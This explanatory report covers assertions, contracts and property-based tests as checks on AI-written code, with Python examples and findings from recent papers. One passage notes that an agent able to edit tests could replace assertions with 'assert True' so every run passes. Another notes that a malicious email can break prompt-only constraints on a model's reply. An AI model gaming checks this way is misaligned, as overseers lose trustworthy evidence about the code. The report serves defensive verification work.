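# Assertions, contracts and property-based tests as checks on AI-written code

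## Example tests, assertions, contracts and properties

Software testing means running a program and judging whether it behaves acceptably. Most tests that programmers write are example tests, which each give one input and its expected output. Other executable checks are more general. An assertion is a condition inside a program that stops or flags the run if it is false. A contract states what must be true when other code calls a function and when the function returns. A property is a statement about a program's behaviour that should hold for every valid input, and a property-based test checks it on many automatically generated inputs. A specification is any checkable statement of what the code should do, and assertions, contracts and properties are all partial specifications. They cover more behaviour than a handful of examples and take less work than a formal proof.

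The techniques are decades old, but the amount of code that nobody reads closely has grown. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that in a single year at Meta, the significant lines of code in each change that a person submitted rose by 106%, and the number of changes per developer per month rose by 51%. If both averages cover the same changes, that is about three times as many lines per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling over the same period. In a survey described in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), 45% of 377 engineers and engineering leaders named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review paid for that survey, and Houck's newsletter also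 comes from a vendor, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

An overseer who cannot read the code can still run it on a few cases. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) describes programmers who find a reasonably wide variety of cases on which a program seems to work, and then believe that it will always work. That inference is unreliable for any program, and more so for one written by a language model. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls such code "plausible by construction", meaning that it looks right, compiles and often passes a few tests, whether or not it does what the user meant.

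### One request, two readings

Lahiri's example is a request that hardly seems to need a specification: given a list of integers, remove duplicates. For the list [1,2,3,2,4], one user may want a single copy of each number, which gives [1,2,3,4]. Another may want only the numbers that had no duplicate in the first place, which gives [1,3,4]. A typical model answers with code for the single-copy reading:

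```python
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))
```

The call to `dict.fromkeys` builds a dictionary with the numbers as its keys. A Python dictionary holds each key once, in order of first arrival, so the later 2 disappears. Suppose that the user wanted [1,3,4] and tries the code on this example test:

```python
assert remove_duplicates([3, 1, 4]) == [3, 1, 4]
```

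The test passes, but it would also pass for code that followed the other reading or returned its input unchanged, because the list contains no repeated number. Testing ten more lists without repeats would not rule out either possibility.

Anyone testing duplicate removal would probably try a list with a duplicate eventually, and an example test that expected [1,3,4] from [1,2,3,2,4] would expose the mismatch. But someone has to think of that input first. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the Python testing library Hypothesis and leads the assurance team at Anthropic, told Software Engineering Radio that programmers who overlook an edge case while writing code are likely to overlook it while testing too. He still thinks almost every good test suite contains some example tests, because they specify exact behaviour in particular cases.

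Two assertions settle the matter for any list. They are Lahiri's, with comments added:

```python
result = remove_duplicates(numbers)

# each number in the result occurs exactly once in the input
assert all(numbers.count(n) == 1 for n in result)
# each number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result
assert all(n in result for n in numbers if numbers.count(n) == 1)
```

Given [1,2,3,2,4], the model's code returns a list that contains 2. The first assertion fails because 2 appears twice in the input. Neither assertion refers to a particular list, so both can run after any call to the function.

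### The oracle problem

Hatfield-Dodds divides testing into choosing inputs and checking that the code did nothing wrong with them. Computers can generate inputs easily, but checking is harder and needs an oracle, which is whatever decides whether an observed output is acceptable. In an example test, the oracle is the expected output, usually worked out by hand. A computer could generate a million lists of integers in moments, but they would be of little use if a person had to write down the right answer for each. The oracle problem is how to tell right outputs from wrong ones, preferably without a person judging every case.

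*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden and notes that researchers have studied oracles far less than how to generate test inputs. Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the oracle comes from. The oracle comes from a formal specification in 317 of them, and from some other artefact, such as an earlier version of the program, in 245. Another 76 rely on faults that are obvious in any program, such as a crash. The remaining 56 deal with cases where no automatic oracle exists and a person must judge.

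Most of these offer little help with the model's `remove_duplicates`. The code does not crash under either reading, and a newly written function has no earlier version to compare with, so the check has to come from a specification or a person. The two assertions are a specification. They save the user from judging each output, but someone still has to decide whether they are the right assertions. Barr and colleagues define a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, but say nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. Lahiri says the user is the only oracle for whether a specification is correct.

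### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

Much of the vocabulary comes from Hoare's paper. He wrote P{Q}R to mean that if assertion P is true before program Q starts, then assertion R will be true when Q finishes. P is the precondition, which must hold of the inputs and state before a function is called. R is the postcondition, which must hold of the result and state when the function returns, given that the precondition held. The two assertions about `remove_duplicates` form a postcondition. The function's precondition is that `numbers` is a list of integers.

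Hoare's worked example is division by repeated subtraction. To divide x by y, the program sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0. While y is no larger than r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The postcondition is that x = r + y × q and r is smaller than y. For 17 divided by 5, the pair (r, q) goes through (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3), and r + 5q equals 17 every time. That equation is an invariant, a condition that must hold at every specified point of a program's run, in this case before and after each pass through the loop. Hoare noted that a proof in his notation establishes the postcondition only if the program finishes. When y = 0, this program loops forever, so the postcondition is never checked.

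Hoare wanted these statements for mathematical proofs, and he credited the treatment largely to Robert Floyd, who had applied it to flowcharts. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, used them in running programs, through the programming language Eiffel. He compares a software contract to an agreement with a courier in Paris. The client hands over a package of at most 5 kilograms and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. The courier has no obligation if the package is too heavy or the client hasn't paid. An Eiffel routine has a `require` clause for the precondition and an `ensure` clause for the postcondition. The contract of a piece of code is the set of its preconditions, postconditions and invariants.

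A contract also shows which code is at fault when a condition fails. In Meyer's scheme, a false precondition is a fault in the calling code, and a false postcondition is a fault in the routine. If a caller passes `remove_duplicates` a list of lists, Python raises an error because a list cannot be a dictionary key. Under the contract, that is the caller's mistake. If the function returns [1,2,3,4] to a user who wanted [1,3,4], the mistake is in the function.

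Meyer also applied invariants to whole data structures. For example, an object that stores a set of numbers, with operations to add and delete them, has the invariant that no number appears twice. This must be true once the object is created and after every operation that outside code can call, but it may be temporarily false during an operation.

### Properties and generated inputs

A postcondition is checked only when something calls the function. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) presents a tool that makes the calls itself. The programmer writes a property as an ordinary Haskell function, and the tool evaluates it on 100 random inputs by default. One property in the paper is that reversing a list twice gives back the original list. This goes beyond a postcondition because it relates two calls to `reverse`, so no single call could violate it.

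Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, put the general form into one line. For a program f with inputs from a set X, a precondition *pre* and a property P, the claim is:

∀x ∈ X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

In words: for every input that meets the precondition, the property holds of that input and its output. X is usually too large to go through, so a property-based test samples from it. The generator is the part of the test that produces the inputs (Hypothesis calls it a strategy), and the oracle evaluates P on each one. In Hypothesis the whole test for the running example is short:

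```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_remove_duplicates(numbers):
    result = remove_duplicates(numbers)
    assert all(numbers.count(n) == 1 for n in result)
    assert all(n in result for n in numbers if numbers.count(n) == 1)
```

The line that begins with `@given` names the generator, here one for lists of integers of any length. An input on which the property fails is called a counterexample. For the model's code, any list with a repeated number is a counterexample, and the first one Hypothesis finds might have fifteen numbers. Hypothesis then tries smaller variations of that list and keeps those that still fail, a process called shrinking. The shortest failing lists contain just two equal numbers, so the user may well see [0, 0], which makes the misunderstanding easy to spot.

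The choice of property matters a lot. A programmer could reasonably test that applying `remove_duplicates` a second time changes nothing, since this is true of a correct version. But it is true under both readings, and also of code that returns its input unchanged, so the test would pass on the model's answer no matter how many lists were generated.

### Sound and complete properties

A sound property accepts all correct behaviour, so it raises no false alarms on valid inputs. The two assertions are sound for the user who wants [1,3,4], because any list of exactly the unrepeated numbers satisfies both. They are not complete, because a complete property rejects all incorrect behaviour and they also accept [1,1,3,4].

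Both words depend on what the user wants. For a user who wanted one copy of each number, the same two lines would be unsound and would reject correct code. Claessen and Hughes give a clearer example of an unsound property. They deliberately misstate a law about reversing two joined lists, and QuickCheck reports a counterexample after one test, although `reverse` is correct.

*Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) had earlier used the same ambiguous request, which comes from HumanEval, a set of Python exercises. The paper shows two postconditions that GPT-4 wrote, one for each reading. For the single-copy reading, GPT-4 required the input and the result to have the same number of distinct values. For the other, it wrote only the first of the two assertions above. The table applies these checks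 to six possible outputs for [1,2,3,2,4].

| Output | Equally many distinct values | First assertion alone | Both assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,3,4] | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| [1,2,3,4] | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [1,2,3,2,4] (input unchanged) | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [] | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| [1,1,3,4] | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| [4,3,1] | rejects | accepts | accepts |

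GPT-4's check for the single-copy reading distinguishes the two readings, but it is a weak check of that reading because it accepts a list that still has all its duplicates. The first assertion alone would also accept an empty list, since a condition on every member of an empty list is always true, but the second assertion catches that case.

Wrong outputs like these are mutants, which are copies of a program or output with a deliberate fault, used to test whether a check catches it. Complete properties are rare, so researchers measure completeness as the share of wrong behaviour that a property rejects. For the user who wants [1,3,4], the table has four clearly wrong outputs: [1,2,3,4], the unchanged input, the empty list and [1,1,3,4]. The first assertion rejects two of them, and both assertions together reject three. The output [4,3,1] is a fifth if order matters, which the request also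 left unspecified.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve. Endres and colleagues point out that the postcondition `true` is correct for every program but useless as a check. Barr and colleagues use "sound" and "complete" the other way round from this report, calling an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct.

### What the check states, where it runs and who controls it

The value of a passing check depends on whether it correctly specifies what the user wants, which inputs it ran on, and who could change it or switch it off.

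In the duplicates example, if a model bases both the code and the property on the same misreading of the request, the code will satisfy the property on every generated list. Testing more lists will not reveal the mistake, so someone who knows the intent has to review the property. The property is two lines long, so this is at least quicker than reviewing a large change.

Even a good property can miss a bug if the test inputs don't trigger it. The simplest integer generator in Claessen and Hughes's paper draws numbers from −20 to 20. About 22% of five-number lists from that range contain a repeat, so a run of 100 such lists is practically certain to catch the model's code. If the generator drew from a billion integers instead, only about one run in a million would include a list with a repeat, and the wrong code would almost always pass. An assertion left on in a finished program also depends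 on inputs, in this case the ones its users supply.

It is easy to overlook who controls the checks because, for most of this history, the people who wrote them wanted them to work. Meyer's Eiffel let programmers choose, when compiling, which assertions would run, and the default was preconditions only. Under that setting, the postcondition for `remove_duplicates` would never run. That was reasonable for programmers looking for their own bugs, but it is riskier when a model has permission to edit the code, the tests and the settings. An agent that can edit the test file can replace both assertions with `assert True`, and every later run will pass. In the survey that Kerner describes, 47% of respondents said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote.

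## How assertions and contracts check a running program

A function that removes duplicates from a list affects nothing but its result. Many functions also change data that later calls will use, so their contracts have to cover that data as well. The made-up class below stores bank balances as whole numbers and moves money between accounts:

```python
class Bank:
    def __init__(self, balances):
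        self.balances = dict(balances)
        self.total = sum(balances.values())

    def check_invariant(self):
        assert sum(self.balances.values()) == self.total

    def transfer(self, source, target, amount):
        self.check_invariant()
        # precondition
        assert source in self.balances and target in self.balances
        assert 0 < amount <= self.balances[source]
        old = dict(self.balances)    # a copy for the postcondition

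        # body
        self.balances[source] -= amount
        self.balances[target] += amount

        # postcondition
        assert self.balances[source] == old[source] - amount
        assert self.balances[target] == old[target] + amount
        self.check_invariant()
```

Transfers should neither create nor destroy money, so the invariant is that the balances always add up to the bank's opening total.

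### One call through its contract

Suppose Ana has 100, Ben 50, Cleo 30 and Dan 20, and a program calls `transfer("Ana", "Ben", 30)`. The invariant holds because the balances add up to 200. The precondition holds because both accounts exist and Ana has at least 30. The function copies the balances, then changes Ana's to 70 and Ben's to 80. The postcondition compares the new balances with the copy and holds because 70 is 100 − 30 and 80 is 50 + 30. The balances still add up to 200, so the invariant still holds and the call returns.

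The function needs the copy because its body overwrites the old balances before the postcondition runs. Contract languages have a notation for old values. In the Java Modeling Language, `\old(x)` means the value of x before the call. Models often misuse this notation. Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, examined 50 incorrect sets of postconditions by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and traced 54% of the failures to misuse of the contract language or its library. More than half of the Java mistakes in that group put something inside `\old` that did not exist before the call. A similar mistake in Python is to write `old = self.balances`, which makes a second name for the same dictionary instead of a copy. The postcondition would then compare 70 with 70 − 30 and fail on correct code.

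The table shows what the checks do with four faulty versions of the body, again for a transfer of 30 from Ana to Ben.

| Fault in the body | Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dan afterwards | Postcondition | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben never receives the money | 70, 50, 30, 20 | fails | fails |
| Cleo receives it instead of Ben | 70, 50, 60, 20 | fails | holds |
| Cleo also loses a fee of 1 | 70, 80, 29, 20 | holds | fails |
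| 10 also moves from Cleo to Dan | 70, 80, 20, 30 | holds | holds |

The invariant doesn't detect the payment to Cleo because the total is still 200. The postcondition doesn't detect Cleo's fee because it covers only Ana's and Ben's accounts. Neither check detects the extra 10 that moves from Cleo to Dan. That requires another assertion, that every balance except Ana's and Ben's equals its old value. Postconditions written by models have similar gaps. In 16% of the incomplete cases that Zhang and Zhai inspected, the postconditions left part of an object's state unconstrained.

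### Which part is at fault

If a program tries to move 130 out of Ana's account, the precondition fails before any money moves, and by Meyer's rule the caller is at fault. A failed postcondition points to a fault in `transfer`, as does an invariant that holds at the start of the call and fails at the end. If the invariant is already false at the start, something damaged the balances earlier, perhaps code that wrote to the dictionary directly.

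Checking on both entry and exit matters most when damage can stay hidden for a long time. *ClassInvGen* (Sun, Agashe and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Z3, an automated theorem prover. In Z3's linked-list class, each element's next neighbour should link back to it. The method that joins two lists asserts this for both lists on entry and again on exit. Without those assertions, a broken link might show up only much later, when unrelated code goes through the list.

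The rule for assigning blame assumes that the contract is right. In the call `transfer("Ana", "Ana", 30)`, the body subtracts 30 from Ana's balance and adds it back, which leaves her with 100. The postcondition requires 70, so it fails, and under the rule the fault lies with `transfer`, although the body did no harm. The precondition should probably have required two different accounts, which would have made this call the caller's mistake. A failed check reliably shows that the code doesn't match the contract, but someone still has to work out which one is wrong.

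More generally, a missing precondition causes this kind of false alarm. For example, the postcondition of a square-root function might require the result squared to be very close to the input. No real number satisfies this for an input of −4, so every square-root function looks faulty unless a precondition excludes negative inputs. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) describes a case in which GPT-5, prompted only for a postcondition, did not specify which inputs were valid. In the paper, models also write preconditions, so that a verification tool can distinguish real bugs from failures caused by invalid inputs.

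### Postconditions written from comments

Programmers often describe what a function should do in a comment but never turn the description into a check. Endres and colleagues tested whether models could turn such comments into checks, using a method they called nl2postcond. They took 525 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects, each with its buggy code, fixed code and tests that expose it. GPT-4 and StarChat, an open model, wrote postconditions for each function that a fix had changed. One prompt gave them the comments and some surrounding code, and another also included the buggy function. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if it passed every test on the fixed version and failed at least one on the buggy version. The models caught 64 of the 525 bugs, or 12.2%.

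One of the 64 bugs was in Apache Commons CLI, a library that formats help text for command-line programs. The comment gave the number of characters to display per line, but the code made every line after the first too long. GPT-4, which had not seen the code, wrote an assertion that no line exceeds the width. The assertion could catch the bug because the comment correctly described what the code should have done.

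The total of 64 is generous because it pools two models and up to 40 postconditions per function. GPT-4 alone caught at most 47 bugs, or 35 when it saw only the comments and context. Even with the better prompt, only about 39% of GPT-4's postconditions were correct. Endres and colleagues could identify the correct ones by running the postconditions on the fixed code, but someone still looking for the bug does not have that code.

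The benchmark also supplied inputs known to trigger each bug. Endres and colleagues compared their method with TOGA, a tool that predicts the expected results of automatically generated tests. TOGA did not have these inputs, and for 52 of the 64 bugs no generated test reached the faulty code. A postcondition in that code would not have caught the bugs on those tests either. The two methods together found 101 bugs, with only five in common, partly because many of the bugs TOGA found involved missing or unexpected exceptions, which nl2postcond did not cover.

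Later work has found somewhat higher rates. *SpecMind* (2026) tested nl2postcond on 384 randomly chosen bugs. The postconditions from nl2postcond distinguished the buggy code from the correct code for 16% to 28% of the bugs, depending on the setting. Zhang and Zhai set a harder task, using 420 Python and Java methods from 121 open-source projects. They counted a set of postconditions as correct if it held on the original code throughout the project's tests, and as complete if it also failed on all of the method's mutants, about 24 per method.

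| Model | Correct, one attempt | Complete, one attempt | Correct, best of five | Complete, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 26% | 80% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63% | 21% | 82% | 29% |

Both models date from 2025, so these figures may understate what current models can do. A short guide to the contract notation raised Claude's single-attempt scores to 81% correct and 28% complete, which suggests that many of the errors were about notation rather than about what the code should do, but it did not close the gap between correct and complete. Zhang and Zhai inspected 50 cases in which a correct set had missed a mutant. In 78% of them, the set constrained the return value too loosely, for example by checking only its type or a rough range. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) gives the example of a sorting function whose postcondition checks only that the output is as long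 as the input, and which therefore accepts a list sorted in the wrong direction.

### Invariants for a whole class

A postcondition covers one function, but an invariant like the bank's constant total applies to every operation on the data. This makes it harder to write, because the author must consider all the operations together. Sun and colleagues' tool, ClassInvGen, uses GPT-4o to write candidate invariants from a C++ class, along with sequences of calls that exercise the class. The tool inserts each candidate at the start and end of every public method and runs the calls. If a candidate doesn't compile or fails during the run, the model can try up to three times to repair it.

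On nine textbook data structures, 77% of the model's invariants passed the existing unit tests without this filter, and all passed with it. Sun and colleagues then found that the invariants caught 118 of the 1,057 mutants the unit tests had missed, or 11.2%. One mutant changed a hash table's load factor, which controls how full the table may get, from 0.75 to −0.75. The unit tests still passed, but an invariant requiring a positive load factor failed. Results varied a lot between structures, with the invariants catching 33 of the 101 missed mutants for a resizable array and none of the 84 for a self-balancing search tree. Some mutants could not be caught this way because they behaved exactly like the original or changed only methods that read data.

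These results apply more to faults introduced later than to faults already in the code. Sun and colleagues corrected a few bugs in the data structures before starting, and the model wrote its invariants from the corrected code. Given faulty code, a model could write an invariant that describes the faulty behavior, and the check would pass. Invariants inferred from test runs have a related weakness. Daikon, an older tool that looks for patterns in recorded runs, inferred that the resizable array's elements were always in increasing order, because the tests happened to add them that way.

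Somebody also has to sort the useful invariants from the rest. ClassInvGen wrote 56 for a class of 1,635 lines in Z3, and one of Z3's main authors reviewed them. The reviewer found 11 distinct invariants that were correct and useful, including two that the developers had already written. Another 16 were correct but useless, such as restatements of a variable's type, and two were wrong. The others were repeats or had limited value. Eleven good invariants are well worth having for a class of that size, but this reviewer already knew the code intimately.

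### Leaving the checks on

Lahiri notes that leaving checks on in a deployed program gives stronger coverage than testing alone, but slows the program down. The right response to a failure is also less obvious than in testing. A failed assertion in a test stops a run that nobody depends on. If the bank's postcondition fails in the deployed program, the function body has already moved the money, so stopping the program leaves the wrong balances in place unless other code restores the old ones.

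Checking a contract can take much more computation than the work it checks. The body of `transfer` changes two numbers, but its contract copies every balance and adds them all up twice. With a million accounts, that takes millions of steps for each payment. A programmer could copy only the two balances involved and check the total once a night, but would then learn about missing money hours after it disappeared.

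Programmers can also switch the checks off. Python's `-O` option, for example, removes every `assert` statement. Removing assertions is safe only if they do nothing except check. The line `assert queue.pop() == order` also takes an item off a queue, so with assertions switched off, the item stays there. Endres and colleagues found that unless they explicitly told models to avoid such side effects, the models tended to write code that changed the program's state, or tests of single values.

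*FlyCatcher* (Souza, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that builds checks for deployed systems from existing tests. One of its examples is a method in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. The method should return the set of children of a data node. Suppose a bug makes it always return an empty set. The existing test calls the method on a new node, adds a child, removes it and calls the method again. The right answer is an empty set both times, so the test passes despite the bug.

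FlyCatcher prompts a model to turn that test into a checker that works for any sequence of calls. The checker keeps its own record of the children, which Souza and colleagues call a shadow state. Whenever the program adds or removes a child, the checker updates its record and compares it with what the method returns. After the first addition, the record has one child and the faulty method returns none, so the assertion fails. The prompt for writing the checker leaves out the code of the methods under test so that the model can't copy the implementation and its faults.

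The tool rejects a checker that doesn't compile, contains no assertion or fails any validation test. It also rejects one that calls a method that changes the system's state, because that call would trigger the checker again in an endless loop. After each rejection, the tool sends the model an error message. In Souza and colleagues' experiment, which started from 400 tests of four large Java systems, Claude Sonnet 4 produced 48 valid checkers without this feedback and 334 with it. Of the 334, 300 also passed when they ran alongside each system's entire test suite.

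The checkers added few detections. In ZooKeeper, 1,822 mutants had survived the original tests, and Souza and colleagues caught 26 of them by rerunning those tests with the checkers on. In a sample of 30 of the other 1,796, 18 behaved just like the original program and so were not real misses, while no test or environment had triggered the fault in the remaining 12. Souza and colleagues also report that FlyCatcher detected 5.2 times as many mutants as T2C, an earlier tool of the same kind. But they ran T2C only on the 26 mutants that FlyCatcher had caught, so the comparison leaves out any that only T2C would have caught.

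Souza and colleagues looked for false alarms by running ZooKeeper for five minutes with each checker, under simulated use and network faults. Of 5.5 million calls to the checkers, 169 failed, and the researchers counted all of these as false alarms. That is about one in 33,000, but if all 80 ZooKeeper checkers ran together at the same rate, an operator would see 169 alarms in five minutes. The alarms may all come from a few bad checkers, which somebody could remove. In the same experiment on Cassandra, a distributed database, none of 37,600 calls failed.

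The checkers made test files run 2.7% longer on ZooKeeper, 17.3% longer on Cassandra and 40.3% longer on HBase, another distributed database. Souza and colleagues expect less overhead in ordinary use, because they timed only the files containing the tests that the checkers were based on. Even so, a 40% overhead would be a strong reason to switch the checks off.

### When the checked output is a model's reply

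Some programs call a language model while they run and act on its reply. Suppose an assistant program reads Ana's emails, prompts a model to list the bills to pay, and passes the reply to `transfer`. The same prompt may produce a different reply tomorrow, and text in an email can influence the reply. If the model returns a payment of 130 and the assistant passes it on unchecked, the precondition of `transfer` fails. The assistant is the caller, so by Meyer's rule it is at fault, even though the amount came from the model.

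Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, studied contracts for such calls. They examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent programs call a model. Of the outputs that these calls produce, 48% can determine what the program does next or run as code, and 73% of those never reach a person. The paper divides the contract for a call into preconditions, constraints in the prompt, and postconditions on the reply. It also grades each constraint by how strongly the program enforces it:

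- **Prompt-only:** the program asks the model to comply and never checks. Ana's assistant might include "never pay more than 50" in its prompt.
- **Code-checked:** the program tests the value and rejects or repairs a bad one, for example by refusing any payment above 50.
- **Capability-bound:** the model has no means of breaking the constraint. If the assistant can only draft payments for Ana to send herself, no reply can move any money.

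A model's mistake or a malicious email can break a prompt-only constraint, while a code-checked one fails only if the check has a bug. Weng and colleagues found 5,017 constraints in the programs, and 78% of them were code-checked or capability-bound. Among constraints in prompts, however, 67% were prompt-only, and many of those would have been easy to check. One trading program's prompt sets a limit of eight market indicators with exact names, but its code checks only that the reply contains a request to use a tool.

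Counting existing checks does not show which ones are missing, so Weng and colleagues used four AI agents to find them. The first described what each call was for, without mentioning how the code did it. The second, which never saw the code, worked out from this description which constraints the call needed. The third listed the constraints the code enforced, and the fourth compared the two lists. Human reviewers checked every step, in full or on a sample.

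The programs fell short on 63% of the 2,699 constraints that the calls needed, and on 72% of the postconditions. Although 82% of the call sites had checks in code both before and after the call, only 5.3% met their whole contract. That measure is strict because a single shortfall counts as failure, and other analysts might have written somewhat different contracts. In the most common shortfall, the program checked the right thing but only for some values or on some paths. Still, the median call site met only a third of its contract, so strictness does not fully explain the 5.3% figure.

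Many of the checks tested the form of a reply but not its meaning. STORM, a program that writes research articles, prompts a model to judge whether a user's topic is appropriate and to answer "Yes." or "No." with a reason. The code rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so it approves the topic if the reply starts with a lower-case "no" or with "I can't help with that". Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional feature that prompts a model to judge whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. The code allows the action if the reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails.

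Weng and colleagues judged that some constraints should be capability-bound, the strongest form of enforcement, but the programs enforced them that way in only 25% of cases. The programs relied on a check in code in another 40% and on just an instruction to the model in 8%.

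## How property-based testing searches for a counterexample

An assertion in a deployed program may wait months for an input that violates it. A property-based test looks for that input before anyone depends on the program. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBT-Bench*, illustrate the idea with a faulty version of quicksort, a standard sorting method. With longer names, it looks like this:

```python
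def quicksort(xs):
    if not xs:
        return []
    pivot = xs[0]
    smaller = [x for x in xs[1:] if x < pivot]
    larger = [x for x in xs[1:] if x > pivot]
    return quicksort(smaller) + [pivot] + quicksort(larger)
```

The function takes the first number as a pivot, sorts the smaller and larger numbers separately, and puts the pivot between them. Any other number equal to the pivot goes into neither group, so it disappears. For example, [3, 1, 3] becomes [1, 3]. A Hypothesis test can check two properties of the result:

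```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_quicksort(xs):
    result = quicksort(xs)
    # the output is sorted
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(result, result[1:]))
    # the output is a permutation of the input
    assert Counter(result) == Counter(xs)
```

The first assertion holds for every list, because losing some numbers doesn't put the others out of order. The second compares how often each number occurs in the input and the output. It fails on [0, 0] because the function returns [0].

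A slightly weaker second check would miss the fault. The opening example in the Hypothesis documentation tests a sorting function by checking that the output is in order and that it equals the input when both are converted to sets. Sets ignore repeats, so the faulty quicksort would pass on lists of integers.

### The search loop

The library runs such a test as a loop:

1. Draw an input from the generator.
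2. If the input doesn't meet the precondition, discard it and go back to step 1.
3. Run the program on the input.
4. Evaluate the property. If it holds, go back to step 1, up to a set number of inputs (100 by default in Hypothesis).
5. If the property fails, shrink the counterexample and report it.

Quicksort accepts any list of integers, so step 2 never discards anything. Binary search, which looks for a number by repeatedly halving a list, works only on a sorted list. Five different numbers in random order are sorted one time in 120, and ten are sorted about one time in 3.6 million. A test that drew lists at random and discarded the unsorted ones would spend nearly all its time on step 2. A better generator draws a random list and sorts it, so every input meets the precondition.

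### Shrinking a counterexample

The first counterexample is often hard to read. *Evaluating Shrinking (Experience Report)* (Keles, Miao and Lampropoulos, 2026) shows a randomly generated search tree with 31 nodes that exposes a fault, although a tree with one node is enough. To shrink a counterexample, the library tries smaller variations of it until it finds one that still fails, then repeats the process from that one, stopping when every variation passes.

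Suppose `quicksort` fails on [7, −3, 12, 7, 0] and the library tries deleting one number at a time:

| Current counterexample | Variations that pass | First variation that still fails |
|---|---|---|
| [7, −3, 12, 7, 0] | [−3, 12, 7, 0] | [7, 12, 7, 0] |
| [7, 12, 7, 0] | [12, 7, 0] | [7, 7, 0] |
| [7, 7, 0] | [7, 0], twice | [7, 7] |
| [7, 7] | [7], twice | none |

Next, the library tries smaller numbers. If it lowers only one of the sevens, it gets a list such as [0, 7], which has no repeat and passes. A library that changes one number at a time therefore stops at [7, 7]. This is a local minimum, meaning that no single step leads to a smaller counterexample, although one exists. A library that also tries lowering equal numbers together reaches [0, 0]. QuickCheck never backtracks during this search, so its final counterexample can depend on the order in which it tries the variations.

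Preconditions make shrinking harder. In QuickCheck, the shrinker is a separate function that has no information about how the generator built the input. If it lowers one number in a sorted list, the result may be unsorted, and binary search may then fail only because the input is invalid. Hypothesis uses integrated shrinking, which simplifies the random choices used to generate the input and reruns the generator with them, so a generator that sorts its lists will also sort the smaller ones.

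*Integrated vs type based shrinking*, an article on the Hypothesis website, calls QuickCheck's method "bad" and the integrated one "good", but measurements by Keles, Miao and Lampropoulos were more mixed. They compared QuickCheck with Hedgehog and Falsify, two Haskell libraries with integrated shrinking, on small programs with planted faults. When the generators produced only valid inputs, 26–56% of Hedgehog's shrinking attempts still reproduced the failure, compared with 5–12% for QuickCheck and 2–3% for Falsify. QuickCheck was usually the fastest of the three, and none of them always produced the smallest counterexamples.

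That comparison used generators from QuickCheck tests, which may have favoured QuickCheck, and it did not include Hypothesis. The researchers also didn't measure how long people took to debug with each counterexample, which they regard as the ultimate test of shrinking.

### Families of properties

The loop needs a property that a computer can evaluate without knowing the right answer in advance. Most properties belong to one of a few families. *How to Specify It!* (Hughes, 2020) presents five general ways to write properties and tries them on eight faulty versions of the same example.

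The most direct kind of property is a stated condition on the result, such as the postcondition "the output is sorted" or "the output is a permutation of the input". The weakest condition is that the program doesn't crash. *Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing* (2026) points out that fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of random inputs, can be seen as checking only that property.

A round-trip test applies an operation and then its inverse, and checks that the result matches the original value. *Etna* (Keles, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes a test that prints a program in a small language as text, parses the text, and compares the result with the original program. Round-trip tests are easy to write, but they miss errors that cancel out. If an encryption function and its decryption function both returned their input unchanged, the test would always pass.

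A test can also compare the program with a simpler model of it. The database ArangoDB has a function, SUBSTITUTE, that replaces one piece of text with another. Naziri and colleagues describe a test, written by an AI agent, that compares SUBSTITUTE's results with those of Python's `replace` method. When the text to search was empty, ArangoDB returned null with a warning, while Python returned an empty string. The developers confirmed the bug and fixed it.

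A metamorphic property relates the outputs of two runs whose inputs differ in a known way. Cronie, a program that runs scheduled jobs, accepts both `@weekly` and `0 0 * * 0` for a job that runs every Sunday at midnight. A test can check that both produce the same schedule without working out what that schedule should be.

Code that keeps data between calls needs a test that generates sequences of operations. For the faulty ZooKeeper method that always returned an empty set, a test could add and remove children at random and, like FlyCatcher's checker, compare the result with its own record after every step. The property would fail the first time that record was not empty. Shrinking would then delete unnecessary operations, leaving only one that adds a child and one that retrieves the children.

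The families overlap, and properties within a family can differ a lot in strength. The table applies several to the faulty quicksort.

| Property | Result on the faulty quicksort |
|---|---|
| The output is sorted | passes on every list |
| Sorting the output again changes nothing | passes on every list |
| Reversing the input doesn't change the output | passes on every list |
| The output equals that of Python's `sorted` | fails on lists with a repeat, such as [0, 0] |
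| Joining the input to itself doubles the length of the output | fails on every list except the empty one |

The last property is metamorphic and catches the fault most easily, because joining a list to itself creates the repeats that trigger it. Even the list [5] is a counterexample. Sorting [5] gives one number, so sorting [5, 5] should give two, but it also gives one.

Naziri and colleagues estimated how often each kind occurs in tests that an AI agent using Claude Opus 5 wrote for ten programs. In 54% of the tests, the main check was a condition on a single outcome, including comparisons with an answer the test calculated itself. Another 21% related two runs, 19% compared the program with another implementation, 3.5% were round trips, and 1.5% checked only for crashes. A model labelled the tests, and a second model gave the same label for 82 of 100 sampled tests.

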